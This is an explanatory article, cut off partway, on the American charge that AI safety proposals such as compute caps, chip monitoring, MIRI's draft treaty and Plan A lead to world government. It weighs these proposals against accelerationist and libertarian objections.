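# The charge that AI safety means one-world government: international AI agencies, compute caps and chip monitoring in American politics

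## Computing power, treaties and what "one-world government" means

AI safety is the field of research and advocacy concerned with the harm advanced artificial intelligence might do, including the loss of human control over it. Some people in the field want governments to agree together on limits for the most capable systems, track the specialised chips that run them, and perhaps found an international agency that checks on everyone. In the United States, these ideas have been criticised by accelerationists (people who want AI developed as fast as possible, with few restrictions), libertarians, media hostile to the United Nations and officials of the Trump administration. In different words, they say that such plans are globalist, meaning that they move power from nations to international elites, or that they lead to a surveillance state or a world government.

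### Why chips attract regulators

Developers build AI models from data, algorithms and computing power, and need skilled people to combine them. Computing power, or "compute", comes mostly from specialised chips in large data centres, which train the model and then run it for users. A government that wants to influence who builds which models could try to control any of these ingredients. Compute is the easiest to control, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), a paper by nineteen researchers from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities.

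Their argument starts from the fact that chips are physical objects, while data, algorithms and trained models are files that cost almost nothing to copy. Somebody has to manufacture a chip, ship it and plug it in, and while one company is using it nobody else can. A seller or a government can therefore withhold chips from a buyer much more easily than algorithms. Large projects are also hard to hide, since they often take thousands of chips in one data centre that draws a great deal of electricity.

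Officials can measure compute, too. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation by a computer, and the size of a training run is roughly the number of chips times their speed times the hours they run. Running 10,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second for 90 days would use about 8 × 10^25 FLOP (less in practice, because chips rarely run at full speed). Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, regulators presume that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP.

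The supply chain for AI chips is extremely concentrated. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the leading chips. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates most of them, and a single Dutch firm, ASML, builds the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. The chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, so a large order leaves a financial paper trail.

Sastry and colleagues list twelve ways policymakers might use computing power to govern AI. Some would only give officials more information. Cloud providers and AI developers would report how much compute they use for training, states would keep an international register of AI chips, and software would check what a data centre is running without exposing its customers' data. "Chip monitoring" covers schemes to register, locate or inspect chips or to check their use. Other measures would steer compute towards some projects and away from others.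 The toughest would enforce rules through the hardware itself. A compute cap, a legal limit on how much computing power a developer may use, could be enforced by physically limiting the links between chips. Several parties might have to agree before a risky training run could start. Outsiders might also be able to disable a chip from a distance, a "remote halt" that critics call a "kill switch".

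The paper does not advocate these measures, and its contributors disagree about which would be desirable. Some of the risks it lists are ones that critics might also raise: threats to personal privacy, leaks of commercial and strategic secrets, and concentration of power. Its first guardrail is to exempt small-scale AI computing and all non-AI computing from the rules. It uses "AI chips" to mean high-end data-centre chips, not laptop processors. It also acknowledges that controlling computing power has limits. Algorithms improve, so the same chips can do more each year. Some narrow models are dangerous and need little compute. States that face controls also have a reason to evade them or build their own supply chains.

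The United States holds roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China holds 15%, according to a 2026 UN scientific panel finding reported in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). An agreement between the two governments could therefore cover about nine-tenths of that total without the other 191 members of the UN, which explains why so many plans begin with Washington and Beijing. Such an agreement would not settle matters permanently, because chips in third countries would become more valuable as soon as the two agreed to hold back.

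### A ladder of authority

Proposals to govern compute often use the same technology but differ in who holds the power. A register of chips is much the same database whether the US Commerce Department or an office in Geneva keeps it. This table ranks the options by how much authority they would move away from the nation state, starting with the least.

| Measure | Who makes and enforces the rule | What a state gives up |
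|---|---|---|
| Domestic registration of chips | A national government, on its own territory | Nothing |
| Export controls | A national government, over what its firms sell abroad | Nothing, for the state that imposes them; foreign buyers lose access |
| Bilateral verification | Two governments, each checking the other | Some secrecy towards one rival, for as long as both stay in |
| Treaty with inspectors | The member states, through a shared inspectorate | The right to turn inspectors away, for as long as it remains a member |
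| Agency with binding powers | A standing body whose orders members must follow | Its veto over particular decisions |
| World state | One authority above all states, with the means to compel them | Sovereignty, with no way out |

All but the last of these have precedents in other fields. Under the INF Treaty of 1987, American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's missile sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention has an international inspectorate in The Hague. The European Union comes closest to an agency with binding powers. Its law takes precedence over its members' national law, and a majority of governments can outvote the rest on many subjects. Members can still leave, as Britain did in 2020.

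A world government is a single authority above states that can make law and enforce it on them. Unlike a treaty, it can bind states that did not consent, and states cannot leave it. A treaty with inspectors meets neither condition, however intrusive the inspections are. An agency with binding powers partly meets the first, because its members consent once to join and are then bound by some decisions they voted against.

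The more careful critics say that a chip register leads to world government, because officials who acquire a power seldom give it back and usually ask for the next. Few critics would say that the register already is a world government. The claim that it leads to one is a forecast about politics, and it needs different evidence from a claim about what a given proposal contains. People on both sides tend to confuse the two. A defender who shows that a draft treaty has an exit clause has addressed what the treaty contains, but not the forecast.

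Most current plans belong in the middle of the ladder. In July 2026, senior people at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the American government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary (Fortune, 2026). The request itself takes no power from any state, though the same tools could later serve an agreement between several. Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published the same month, proposes a US-China slowdown with bilateral verification. A draft treaty against superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans at nearly every mental task) goes a step further. So does a call for international "red lines" on AI, whose backers want a list of prohibitions, auditable checks and "an independent body established by the Parties to oversee implementation" (quoted in Gizmodo).

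The body that a group of scientists proposed in 2024 is harder to classify. According to Fortune (2024), it would "ensure states adopt and implement" minimum safety measures, including model registration, disclosure and tripwires (warning signs, agreed in advance, that trigger action). Its classification depends on what "ensure" means. If the body would only publish a list of who has complied, it is an inspectorate. If it could impose penalties, it is an agency with binding powers, and sovereigntists, who oppose giving international bodies authority over national decisions, have a real objection to it.

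The United States has so far adopted only relatively weak measures. It began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. In June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which sets up a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to a frontier model (one at or near the highest capability reached so far) before releasing it. Tanner and colleagues note that the order expressly disclaims mandatory licensing.

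### What the UN has, and what it can order

In 2023 an advisory body to UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for global governance of AI. In September 2024 it recommended a scientific panel, like those that assess climate change and atomic radiation, and a regular policy meeting that would draw on the panel's work. Governments promised both that month in the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital policy, and the General Assembly approved them by consensus in August 2025. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes this sequence.

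The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members and a three-year remit. Its co-chairs are the journalist Maria Ressa and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who was also one of the compute paper's nineteen authors. In June 2026 the panel warned that AI could "cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or due to malicious users", according to UN India's *From AI to ‘killer robots’* (2026). The panel made no policy recommendations. Tanner and colleagues write that the co-chairs left them out because they thought advice would politicise the evidence.

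The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting whose first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, drew delegates from all 193 UN member states, along with companies, academics and civil society groups. A second session will follow in New York in May 2027, and the Dialogue's mandate currently ends there, according to participants in a forum that Tanner and colleagues summarised. More than 1,500 written submissions came in before the Geneva session. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, meaning help for countries that lack the infrastructure and skills to use AI, while most other groups put safety first. This record gives little sign that UN members are eager to shut down data centres, and many of them want more AI than they have.

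None of these can bind a state. The panel publishes reports, the dialogue is a forum for discussion, and the compact is a political promise. Under the UN Charter, the General Assembly can only make recommendations, except on matters such as the UN's own budget. The Security Council can issue binding orders, but the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto them. A UN decision on AI could therefore bind the United States only if Washington chose not to veto it in the Council or ratified a treaty.

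Even people who want the UN to do more describe the present arrangements as weak. One of them is Oweke, who formerly represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. In *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?*, he finds that the existing standards, resolutions and summits all lack broad scope, broad membership or a means of enforcement, and often more than one of these. He includes the Framework Convention on AI, a treaty that binds only the states that ratify it. The convention comes from the Council of Europe, which is separate from both the UN and the EU.

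The most ambitious official text so far is *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), a joint appeal of 21 September 2026 signed by European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen and leaders from twenty countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya and Singapore. The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before they deploy a model, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds.

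"Explore" and "convene" are modest verbs. Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reported that the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, who launched the appeal with Finland's president, likened the institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency. That agency inspects countries that have accepted inspections and reports violations to the Security Council, but it cannot punish anyone itself. On the ladder, Støre's comparison points to a treaty with inspectors.

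The appeal creates no agency, sets no thresholds and imposes no tests, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) pointed out. None of the five countries with a Security Council veto, including the United States and China, signed at the launch. The signatories therefore lacked the chips and the Security Council votes that a binding regime would need. Guterres welcomed the appeal the same day, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026), as the scientific panel released a brief on the risk that humans lose control of AI.

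Two months later UN members did vote on AI, and the result doesn't fit well with a split between globalists and defenders of the nation. Russia proposed a draft resolution in the General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and development questions. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it, and Brazil, India and China were among the supporters, according to the Russian outlet 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026). The committee approved it in late November by 79 votes to 57. Russian reports give 42 abstentions, while EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which relied on a UN press release, gives 47.

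The draft would affirm the UN's role in discussions of non-military AI and support the panel and the dialogue. The United States, whose administration rejects UN governance of AI outright, objected. So did the European Union, though von der Leyen had signed the September appeal. Russia's deputy envoy told reporters that Western states disliked the passages on sharing technology and on preventing a few companies and countries from monopolising AI, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026), though this is Russia's account of its opponents' motives. The full Assembly is due to vote in December 2026, and the text would be only a recommendation if adopted.

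China is promoting its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Tanner and colleagues report that 29 countries signed an agreement in July 2026 to establish it, with a provisional seat in Shanghai. Chinese officials describe it as a platform for cooperation on innovation, which would put it below even bilateral verification on the ladder.

### The critics

The charge of world government comes from four sources, which mean different things by it. Accelerationists and libertarians hold that control over AI leads to tyranny, whoever exercises it. The investor Peter Thiel worries that the fear of catastrophe will itself produce a world state. The Trump administration defends national sovereignty and has dismissed warnings about AI as a "hoax". The anti-UN right, whose best-known organisation is the John Birch Society, an anti-communist group founded in 1958, was warning of world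 government decades before anyone proposed monitoring AI chips. These critics and the people who propose limits on AI disagree about whether chip monitoring would reach ordinary people or only data centres, and whether a treaty could work without a world authority behind it. Observers also disagree about whether the charge is the old argument against the UN applied to AI or the work of a new coalition.

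## The case for international limits on AI computing power

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) is one of the texts that critics of AI safety quote most, though it mentions AI as only one of several possible dangers. Bostrom asks how a civilisation could survive the invention of a weapon that almost anyone could make. He describes a surveillance state in detail and explains why people might one day need it, which makes the paper useful to anyone who suspects that AI safety leads to such a state.

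### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn and being unable to put them back. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He thinks humanity has avoided drawing one by luck rather than care.

In his main example, physics is different, and a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery are enough to make an atomic bomb. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make, and only nine states have nuclear weapons. If the materials were so common, governments could not confiscate all the glass in the world, and harsh penalties would not deter everyone. If one person in a million wanted to destroy a city whatever the consequences for themselves, there would be about 8,000 such people.

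Bostrom's hypothesis is that technology, if it keeps developing, will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". He means that states cannot reliably stop a determined individual, that nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their security is at stake, and that some people will always be willing to do terrible harm at their own expense. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of humanity, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. He calls the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

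Bostrom first considers milder remedies, such as delaying dangerous research, changing people's motives, restricting materials and deterring criminals. Each helps with some dangers, but none would stop people from building a bomb out of household materials. The only solution he sees for that is "preventive policing" that catches almost everyone who tries. When the danger comes from states, he thinks the world would need global governance strong enough to make rivals keep their agreements.

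He then imagines the most intensive form of such policing, which he calls the "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that stream to the cloud. AI software classifies what the wearer is doing and passes anything suspicious to a "freedom officer", who can question the wearer or send a drone or a police unit. People may remove the tag only in places that have their own sensors. Bostrom calculates that watching everyone on Earth would cost about $140 a person each year, less than 1 per cent of world GDP.

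He endorses something much narrower. He concludes that the hypothesis gives a "pro tanto" reason to strengthen surveillance and global governance, meaning a reason in favour that others may outweigh. He writes that the paper "offers no judgment about the overall balance". He also warns that despots could use the tools to prevent rebellion, and that a world government that fell to a bad ideology might never let anyone try an alternative. He suggests starting with modest measures, such as background checks for staff in certain biology labs and better tracking of the labs' materials.

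Other parts of Bostrom's argument give critics better material than the panopticon. He argues that a dangerous discovery might leave only hours or days to respond, so the surveillance system would have to be built beforehand and kept on standby. He admits that this risks "turnkey totalitarianism" and suggests a design that would operate only with the consent of several independent parties. But he also writes that some added risk of totalitarianism might be worth accepting. In a scenario where one person could start a pandemic that kills billions, he calls a country that refuses the necessary monitoring, perhaps because its constitution protects privacy, a "delinquent member of the international community". He adds that, for the purposes of his hypothesis, one superpower dominant enough to impose its own scheme in an emergency would do as well as an international institution.

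Bostrom does conclude that a world state, or something with equivalent power, would be needed, but only if there is a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nothing milder would work. For AI, the second condition matters more than the surveillance tags he describes. He calls restricting access to materials a great way to reduce some threats, and it fails only when the materials are everywhere. AI chips are at present scarce, much more like plutonium than like glass. As long as powerful AI needs scarce chips, someone who accepts his whole argument could favour controls on large data centres so that nobody has to monitor homes.

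### Two proposals from 2023

In March 2023 *Time* published "Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down" by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He was responding to an open letter that asked laboratories for a six-month pause, which he thought far too little. He expected that building a superhuman AI under present conditions would most likely kill everyone on Earth. He wanted governments to stop all large training runs, cap the computing power anyone could use, lower the cap as algorithms improved, and track every AI chip sold, with no exception for militaries.

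Yudkowsky's best-remembered line is about countries that stay outside the agreement. He wrote that governments should be willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" and should fear a war between nations less than a breach of the moratorium. He also wanted nuclear powers to accept some risk of a nuclear exchange. He meant the airstrikes literally, but as a way for governments to enforce an agreement, not as a call for private violence.

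The article's proposal involves no world authority, because national air forces would enforce it. A small country that declined to sign would still lose the power to decide for itself. The ladder in the previous section covers only the authority that states hand to international bodies, not the authority that strong states exercise over weak ones. Sovereigntists in small countries have at least as much reason to worry about the second kind.

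Yudkowsky has not softened his demand. In September 2025 he and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book whose title states its thesis. Two months later, their colleagues at MIRI turned the demand into a treaty text with procedures and limits on the use of force.

Two months after the *Time* article, OpenAI published a post called "Governance of superintelligence". In it Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, who then led the company, wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA for superintelligence efforts". This international authority would oversee any project above a certain level of capability or computing power, and could inspect systems, require audits and restrict how widely developers deployed them. The post suggested tracking compute and energy use to make this work. Companies and open-source projects could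 build models below the threshold without licences or audits. Each country would decide what an AI may say.

The body OpenAI described could restrict what companies deploy, which the International Atomic Energy Agency cannot do. It therefore belongs among agencies with binding powers, one level above the IAEA, to which OpenAI compared it.

Its backers have since diverged. Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and co-founded a rival company, Safe Superintelligence. In May 2025 Altman told a Senate committee that requiring government approval before companies release powerful models would be disastrous for America's lead. Senior people at OpenAI nevertheless signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026, a request to Washington rather than to an international body.

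### The draft agreement of November 2025

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a treaty article by article, which the 2023 texts did not do. All four authors work on MIRI's technical governance team.

Scher and colleagues start from the claim that many experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10 per cent. In a 2023 survey, 38 per cent of respondents from top AI conferences gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an "extremely bad" outcome if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. These figures are opinions about something that has never happened, so nobody can check them against a record. Scher and colleagues answer that governments already take strict precautions against far less likely disasters, for example in the nuclear industry.

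They then argue that one country cannot act alone. They estimate that if the United States paused by itself, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that if the two countries paused without anyone else, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Because they believe a superintelligence built anywhere would endanger everyone, they conclude that the halt must be global. Most of what critics dislike in the draft follows from this step. Someone who rejects it but accepts the same evidence about risk could still support a domestic regulator or a pact between two powers.

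The treaty would treat training runs differently according to their size.

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report and no approval |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | The government reports the run in advance, with its code and data; American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it in writing |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned, though the treaty's technical body could make exceptions for safe uses such as medical technology or self-driving cars |

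The upper limit is a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the upper limit by mid-2025. People could keep using those models, but nobody could train them further with more than 10^23 FLOP.

The hardware rule would require anyone who owns more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, to keep them in a declared facility under monitoring. The H100 is an Nvidia data-centre chip, and sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. The 16-chip threshold comes from the training limits. Running at half capacity, 16 H100s need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24, so people could experiment in private but could not easily train a banned model.

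States would have 120 days to find and register these clusters. They would then update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any of the chips. Large data centres would stay where they are, in private hands. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a bigger facility and use them remotely.

Ordinary people might be affected if the threshold were lowered. The treaty's technical body could do that, and Scher and colleagues mention 8 as a possibility. They also want governments to make a reasonable effort to monitor sales of anything more powerful than a single H100, to prevent anyone from secretly building a cluster out of individually bought chips.

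Inspectors would check what the chips in the declared facilities were doing, using methods such as cameras and measurements of power use. One option would let the treaty's governing council remotely disable chips whose use it could not verify. Monitors would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre, and the council could limit how many the world produced each year.

#### Restrictions on research

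Limits on hardware would not work for long, because algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and the clusters that inspectors have to watch would shrink just as fast. Eventually ordinary home computers would be dangerous. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers, and they write that doing so is "certainly not morally desirable".

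Scher and colleagues would instead have treaty members restrict research on better general training methods, on training spread over many small sites, and on faster AI chips. Members would ban some of this research outright and have to prevent anyone from publishing or teaching it. Each country would have an agency that kept in touch with researchers and penalised violations. American and Chinese officials could interview scientists who had worked on restricted topics, monitor their employment and place auditors in some organisations. In a footnote, they suggest that governments might explore treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would remain legal.

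These clauses affect individuals much more directly than the chip register does. They restrict what specialists may write and teach, and Scher and colleagues estimate that they concern thousands or tens of thousands of people. One American precedent they cite is the "born secret" rule, which treats information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone produces it. The Supreme Court has never decided whether that rule is compatible with the First Amendment. Scher and colleagues call research bans "normally a bad idea" and say they regret needing one, but they would control a small number of researchers now so that governments never have a reason to inspect everyone's computer.

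#### Who decides, and who must obey

An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. It would act by consensus, so the United States could block any decision, and each member could veto decisions of the technical body beneath it. The head of that body could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days without the council's approval. Inspectors could demand access to a suspected site within 24 hours, but only with the council's consent and at most 20 times a year in any one country.

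Washington would therefore keep more control than the phrase "international agency" suggests, except that inspectors from either country could refuse permission for any training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. A Chinese official could stop an American company's medium-sized project in the United States, and an American official could do the same in China. This power goes well beyond the INF inspections, which gave Soviet officers no say in what American laboratories worked on.

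Members outside the council would have much less say. They could recommend amendments, but an amendment would take effect as soon as the council's members agreed on it. The other members would be subject to the binding powers of an agency that two governments control.

A country that stayed out would normally be unable to buy AI chips from members. If it appeared to be building superintelligence, any member could take what the draft calls "Protective Actions". Except in an emergency, members would first try measures such as sanctions. After that, the draft would permit cyber-attacks, seizure of chips and, as Yudkowsky had earlier proposed, military strikes on hardware. The country that acted would have to state publicly what it was targeting and when it would stop, and could not use the operation to annex territory or change a government. Other members would promise not to retaliate.

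Scher and colleagues expect that some states might withdraw, and they propose limiting chip production partly to slow down any that do. A state that left could also face the same measures as other non-members if it resumed the banned work. No country could fully escape the rule on this one subject, even if it had never agreed to it.

The draft therefore comes close to both marks of a world government, since countries would be ruled without their consent and could not leave, but only for a single activity. It would create no world legislature or army, and national militaries would enforce it. Critics could more accurately call it "a cartel of two great powers" than a "world government", although the other 191 UN members may be no less worried by that.

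Scher and colleagues address the charge of authoritarianism themselves. They concede that a government could abuse the centralised infrastructure, the monitoring of training and the tracking of researchers, but argue that the present course is worse. If a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, they say, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in existence, with little public oversight. This is a good answer for readers who share their forecast, but it gives those who doubt that superintelligence is coming no reason to accept the risk of abuse.

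They also argue that the American government already conducts extensive surveillance, including of Americans, and already restricts nuclear research. A libertarian is unlikely to find this reassuring and could cite it as evidence of what governments do with such powers.

They do not expect any government to sign soon. They write that the political will does not exist, and they suggest starting with transparency measures and building up.

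### Plan A

MIRI's draft would stop the development of more capable AI, possibly for decades. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit, wants to slow that development and make it public. The project released Plan A, subtitled "The least bad plan we currently know of", on 9 July 2026 in a 90-page edition, according to Hamamoto's *What Is AI 2040?*. The project's previous scenario, *AI 2027*, ended in either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power, as Rodriguez and Cox note in their introduction to an interview about Plan A.

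AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes itself as "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it to 2040. Scott Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that America "makes only good choices" in the story, while other countries behave naturally and try to thwart it when that suits them. He describes the plan as a floor against which people can judge other proposals. The assumption about America is a large one for readers worried about the abuse of power, because it settles in advance how one of the two governments in charge would behave.

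The plan depends on the same assumption about hardware as MIRI's draft. Buteau, in *AI 2040 Is a Governance Plan Not a Forecast*, calls it "an international bargain around compute" and points out that it assumes the most dangerous progress needs large data centres and scarce chips. If that is right, two governments that distrust each other can still monitor the hardware that matters, which they could not do if a dangerous model could run on modest hardware.

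A short summary, *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), gives a target of tracking 98.5 per cent of chips through audited data centres called "whitesites". The technology to let each side check the other without trusting it would take one or two years to develop, and the plan assumes that nobody could build up untrackable computing power for about ten years. The target would leave 15,000 of every million chips unaccounted for. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the total. By that standard, the target becomes weaker as the world makes more chips.

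Under the deal, Washington and Beijing could each bring about a halt, and each could deprive the other of the means to race ahead. hardlyworking1, in *Executive summary*, lists "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction" among the ways to keep AI progress reversible. The name borrows from the nuclear doctrine in which neither side attacks because the other could destroy it in return. The arrangement would require more of each government than ordinary bilateral verification does.

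Plan A's approach to research is almost the opposite of MIRI's. According to the summary, its "Total Research Transparency" regime would require all frontier companies to open-source their algorithms and provide access to their models. Buteau says many companies and countries could then catch up with the leaders, and no one could gain a sudden advantage from a secret discovery. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, has stressed that the regulations mostly concern what people do with giant clusters and don't restrict ideas.

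The plan would still make new open-weight models illegal. Anyone with the hardware can modify a model whose parameters are public, and no government can recall it. Accelerationists and libertarians see open models as a defence against concentrated power, so this clause is an obvious target for them. The plan would also reserve a share of computing power for countries other than the United States and China, giving them a reason to join. MIRI's draft mostly leaves such incentives to later negotiation.

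Plan A would leave scientists free to publish and would spread knowledge widely, so it avoids the interviews and employment checks in MIRI's draft. But if algorithms keep improving at the rate Scher and colleagues cite, publishing all of them would hasten the day when small computers are enough. MIRI's draft would delay that day by policing research. A critic who fears surveillance has to decide whether monitoring some researchers soon is worse than risking a later demand to monitor everyone, which neither group can promise to prevent.

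In the scenario, AI grows rapidly in the early 2030s. A pause follows in the middle of the decade, once models match human geniuses, so that researchers can work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Governments then allow companies to deploy millions of such systems. Rodriguez and Cox note that economic growth would still be very fast even with this slowdown. According to hardlyworking1's summary, once people are certain that the AI systems are fully aligned, they "hand off control to them". People worried about a world authority may find this handoff more alarming than the chip register.

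Plan A would move from bilateral verification towards a treaty with inspectors as other countries joined. It does not propose a world government. A critical essay, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, argues that the plan creates too little authority, because it describes in detail how governments would see all use of computing power but contains "No Actual Decision Procedures". If that is fair, the plan does not yet settle what happens when Washington and Beijing disagree about a data centre, and how such disputes are resolved would determine how much power each government would give up.

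### ControlAI's campaign for a treaty

ControlAI, an advocacy group Andrea Miotti founded in London, runs a mass campaign, unlike Scher and colleagues, who wrote for negotiators, and the AI Futures Project, which wrote a scenario. In 2026 ControlAI is campaigning for an international treaty to ban superintelligence. It lobbies legislators directly, and by the end of 2025 more than a hundred British parliamentarians had backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems.

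The fullest version of its policy is *A Narrow Path*, which Miotti and three colleagues published in 2024. They want governments to prohibit superintelligence for twenty years, along with some of the steps towards it, such as building AI systems that improve other AI systems or can break out of the environment their developers keep them in. National regulators would license powerful models, with limits on the computing power developers may use. A treaty would then create an international commission to oversee those limits, a tribunal for disputes and a shared research laboratory.

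A ban on superintelligence sounds simpler than MIRI's treaty and is easier to explain to a member of parliament, but it also needs a way to detect violations. Like MIRI, ControlAI proposes measuring and limiting computing power. Its commission and tribunal would count as agencies with binding powers, since member states would have to accept decisions they had not made themselves. They would not amount to a world government, because states would join by treaty and the institutions would have no authority outside AI. They would still have more power than the inspectorate that many supporters of a ban may have in mind when they sign.

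## The accelerationist and libertarian case: control of AI leads to tyranny

Somebody would have to detect violations of a ban on superintelligence, and accelerationists and libertarians doubt that this policing could stay limited. They object mainly to what control would require in practice, so the wording of a particular treaty matters little to them, and a national regulator worries them almost as much as an international one. Most versions of their argument have five steps.

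1. AI is software and knowledge, which people can copy, publish and learn. This is an empirical claim.
2. To stop AI everywhere, someone would have to watch everyone able to build it. This is also empirical, and depends on how many people can build it.
3. Only a very powerful authority could do the watching. This is a claim about politics, on which evidence can bear.
4. That authority would not give the power back. This is a forecast, and its support comes from history.
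5. The cure would therefore be worse than the disease, which is speculative. This mixes an estimate of probability with a judgement of value about how bad lasting tyranny is compared with a catastrophe.

As with Bostrom's argument, most of the force goes if dangerous AI keeps needing scarce chips.

### Andreessen, Thierer and the e/acc movement

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made most of this case in one passage of his June 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World". He wrote that AI, unlike plutonium, consists of maths and code, and that anyone can learn to build it from free courses and open-source software. Stopping it, he argued, would take so much oppression that no society worth protecting would remain, and he asked readers to imagine "a world government monitoring and controlling all computers". The passage is about criminals who misuse AI, and he proposed to deal with them by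 enforcing existing laws and giving defenders better AI. He dismissed the risk of extinction, arguing that a program is no more likely than a toaster to come alive and want things, and complained that the people who fear it offer no testable hypothesis.

Andreessen is right that code spreads, but his comparison with plutonium passes over the chips.

In "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", published that October, he listed "existential risk" among the ideas of a campaign against technology, and wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", because AI would have prevented some deaths. By this argument, even a slowdown that never led to tyranny would do harm if it delayed new medicines by ten years.

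In "Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues around AI and Robotics" (June 2023), Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, argues that worldwide controls strict enough to be reliable would themselves be a grave danger. He treats Bostrom's panopticon as a warning of where they lead. He also doubts that they would work, since states have broken weapons treaties before and rivals such as China and Russia would have strong reasons to cheat. He prefers voluntary codes, professional standards and regular contact between governments. His two objections are in tension, because a regime too weak to restrain Russia is unlikely to tyrannise the world, though it could still heavily burden people in the countries that obey it.

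The online movement e/acc, or "effective accelerationism", grew up in 2022 around the physicist Guillaume Verdon, who posted as "Beff Jezos" until *Forbes* identified him in December 2023. Its writers see technological growth as something close to a natural process that people should not obstruct. They argue that AI is most dangerous when a few companies or governments hold it, and that safety rules lead to this because only the largest firms can afford to comply. They want powerful models to spread as widely as possible, including as open weights. That remedy makes sense if the harm a malicious user can do with a powerful model is limited, which their opponents deny.

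Some libertarians worry more about what governments will do with AI than about rules for AI developers. Digital Spirits' *AI Alignment and Future Threats*, a spring 2023 essay, describes the main alignment problem of the past century as "constraining state surveillance, power and violence". Its examples include police drones that film homes without a warrant and software that would automate requests to remove posts from social media. In *Debate*, an exchange in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, Bailey argued for regulating AI, specifically to restrain government use of facial recognition.

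The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimates that a given level of AI ability becomes ten times cheaper every year. At that rate, he says, watching every corner of the United States would cost the government $3 billion in a year's time, $300 million the year after, and less than remodelling the White House by 2030. He argues that only the political expectation that America doesn't do such things would then prevent it. If he is right, a government could use cheap AI to oppress people without a chip register. Leaving AI alone would not avoid the tyranny that accelerationists fear, and might bring it sooner. A libertarian can still answer that the remedy is to leave the chips alone and restrict the government, with warrants and limits on what officials may collect.

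### The paper that Brian Chau read

Brian Chau, who later ran the Alliance for the Future, a lobby group opposed to restrictions on AI, made the boldest claim. His *No One Disagrees That AI Safety Requires Totalitarianism*, written for From the New World in the second half of 2023, comments on a single paper. He presents that paper as proof that people close to effective altruism, a movement that funds much AI safety work, have concluded on their own that "total authoritarianism is necessary".

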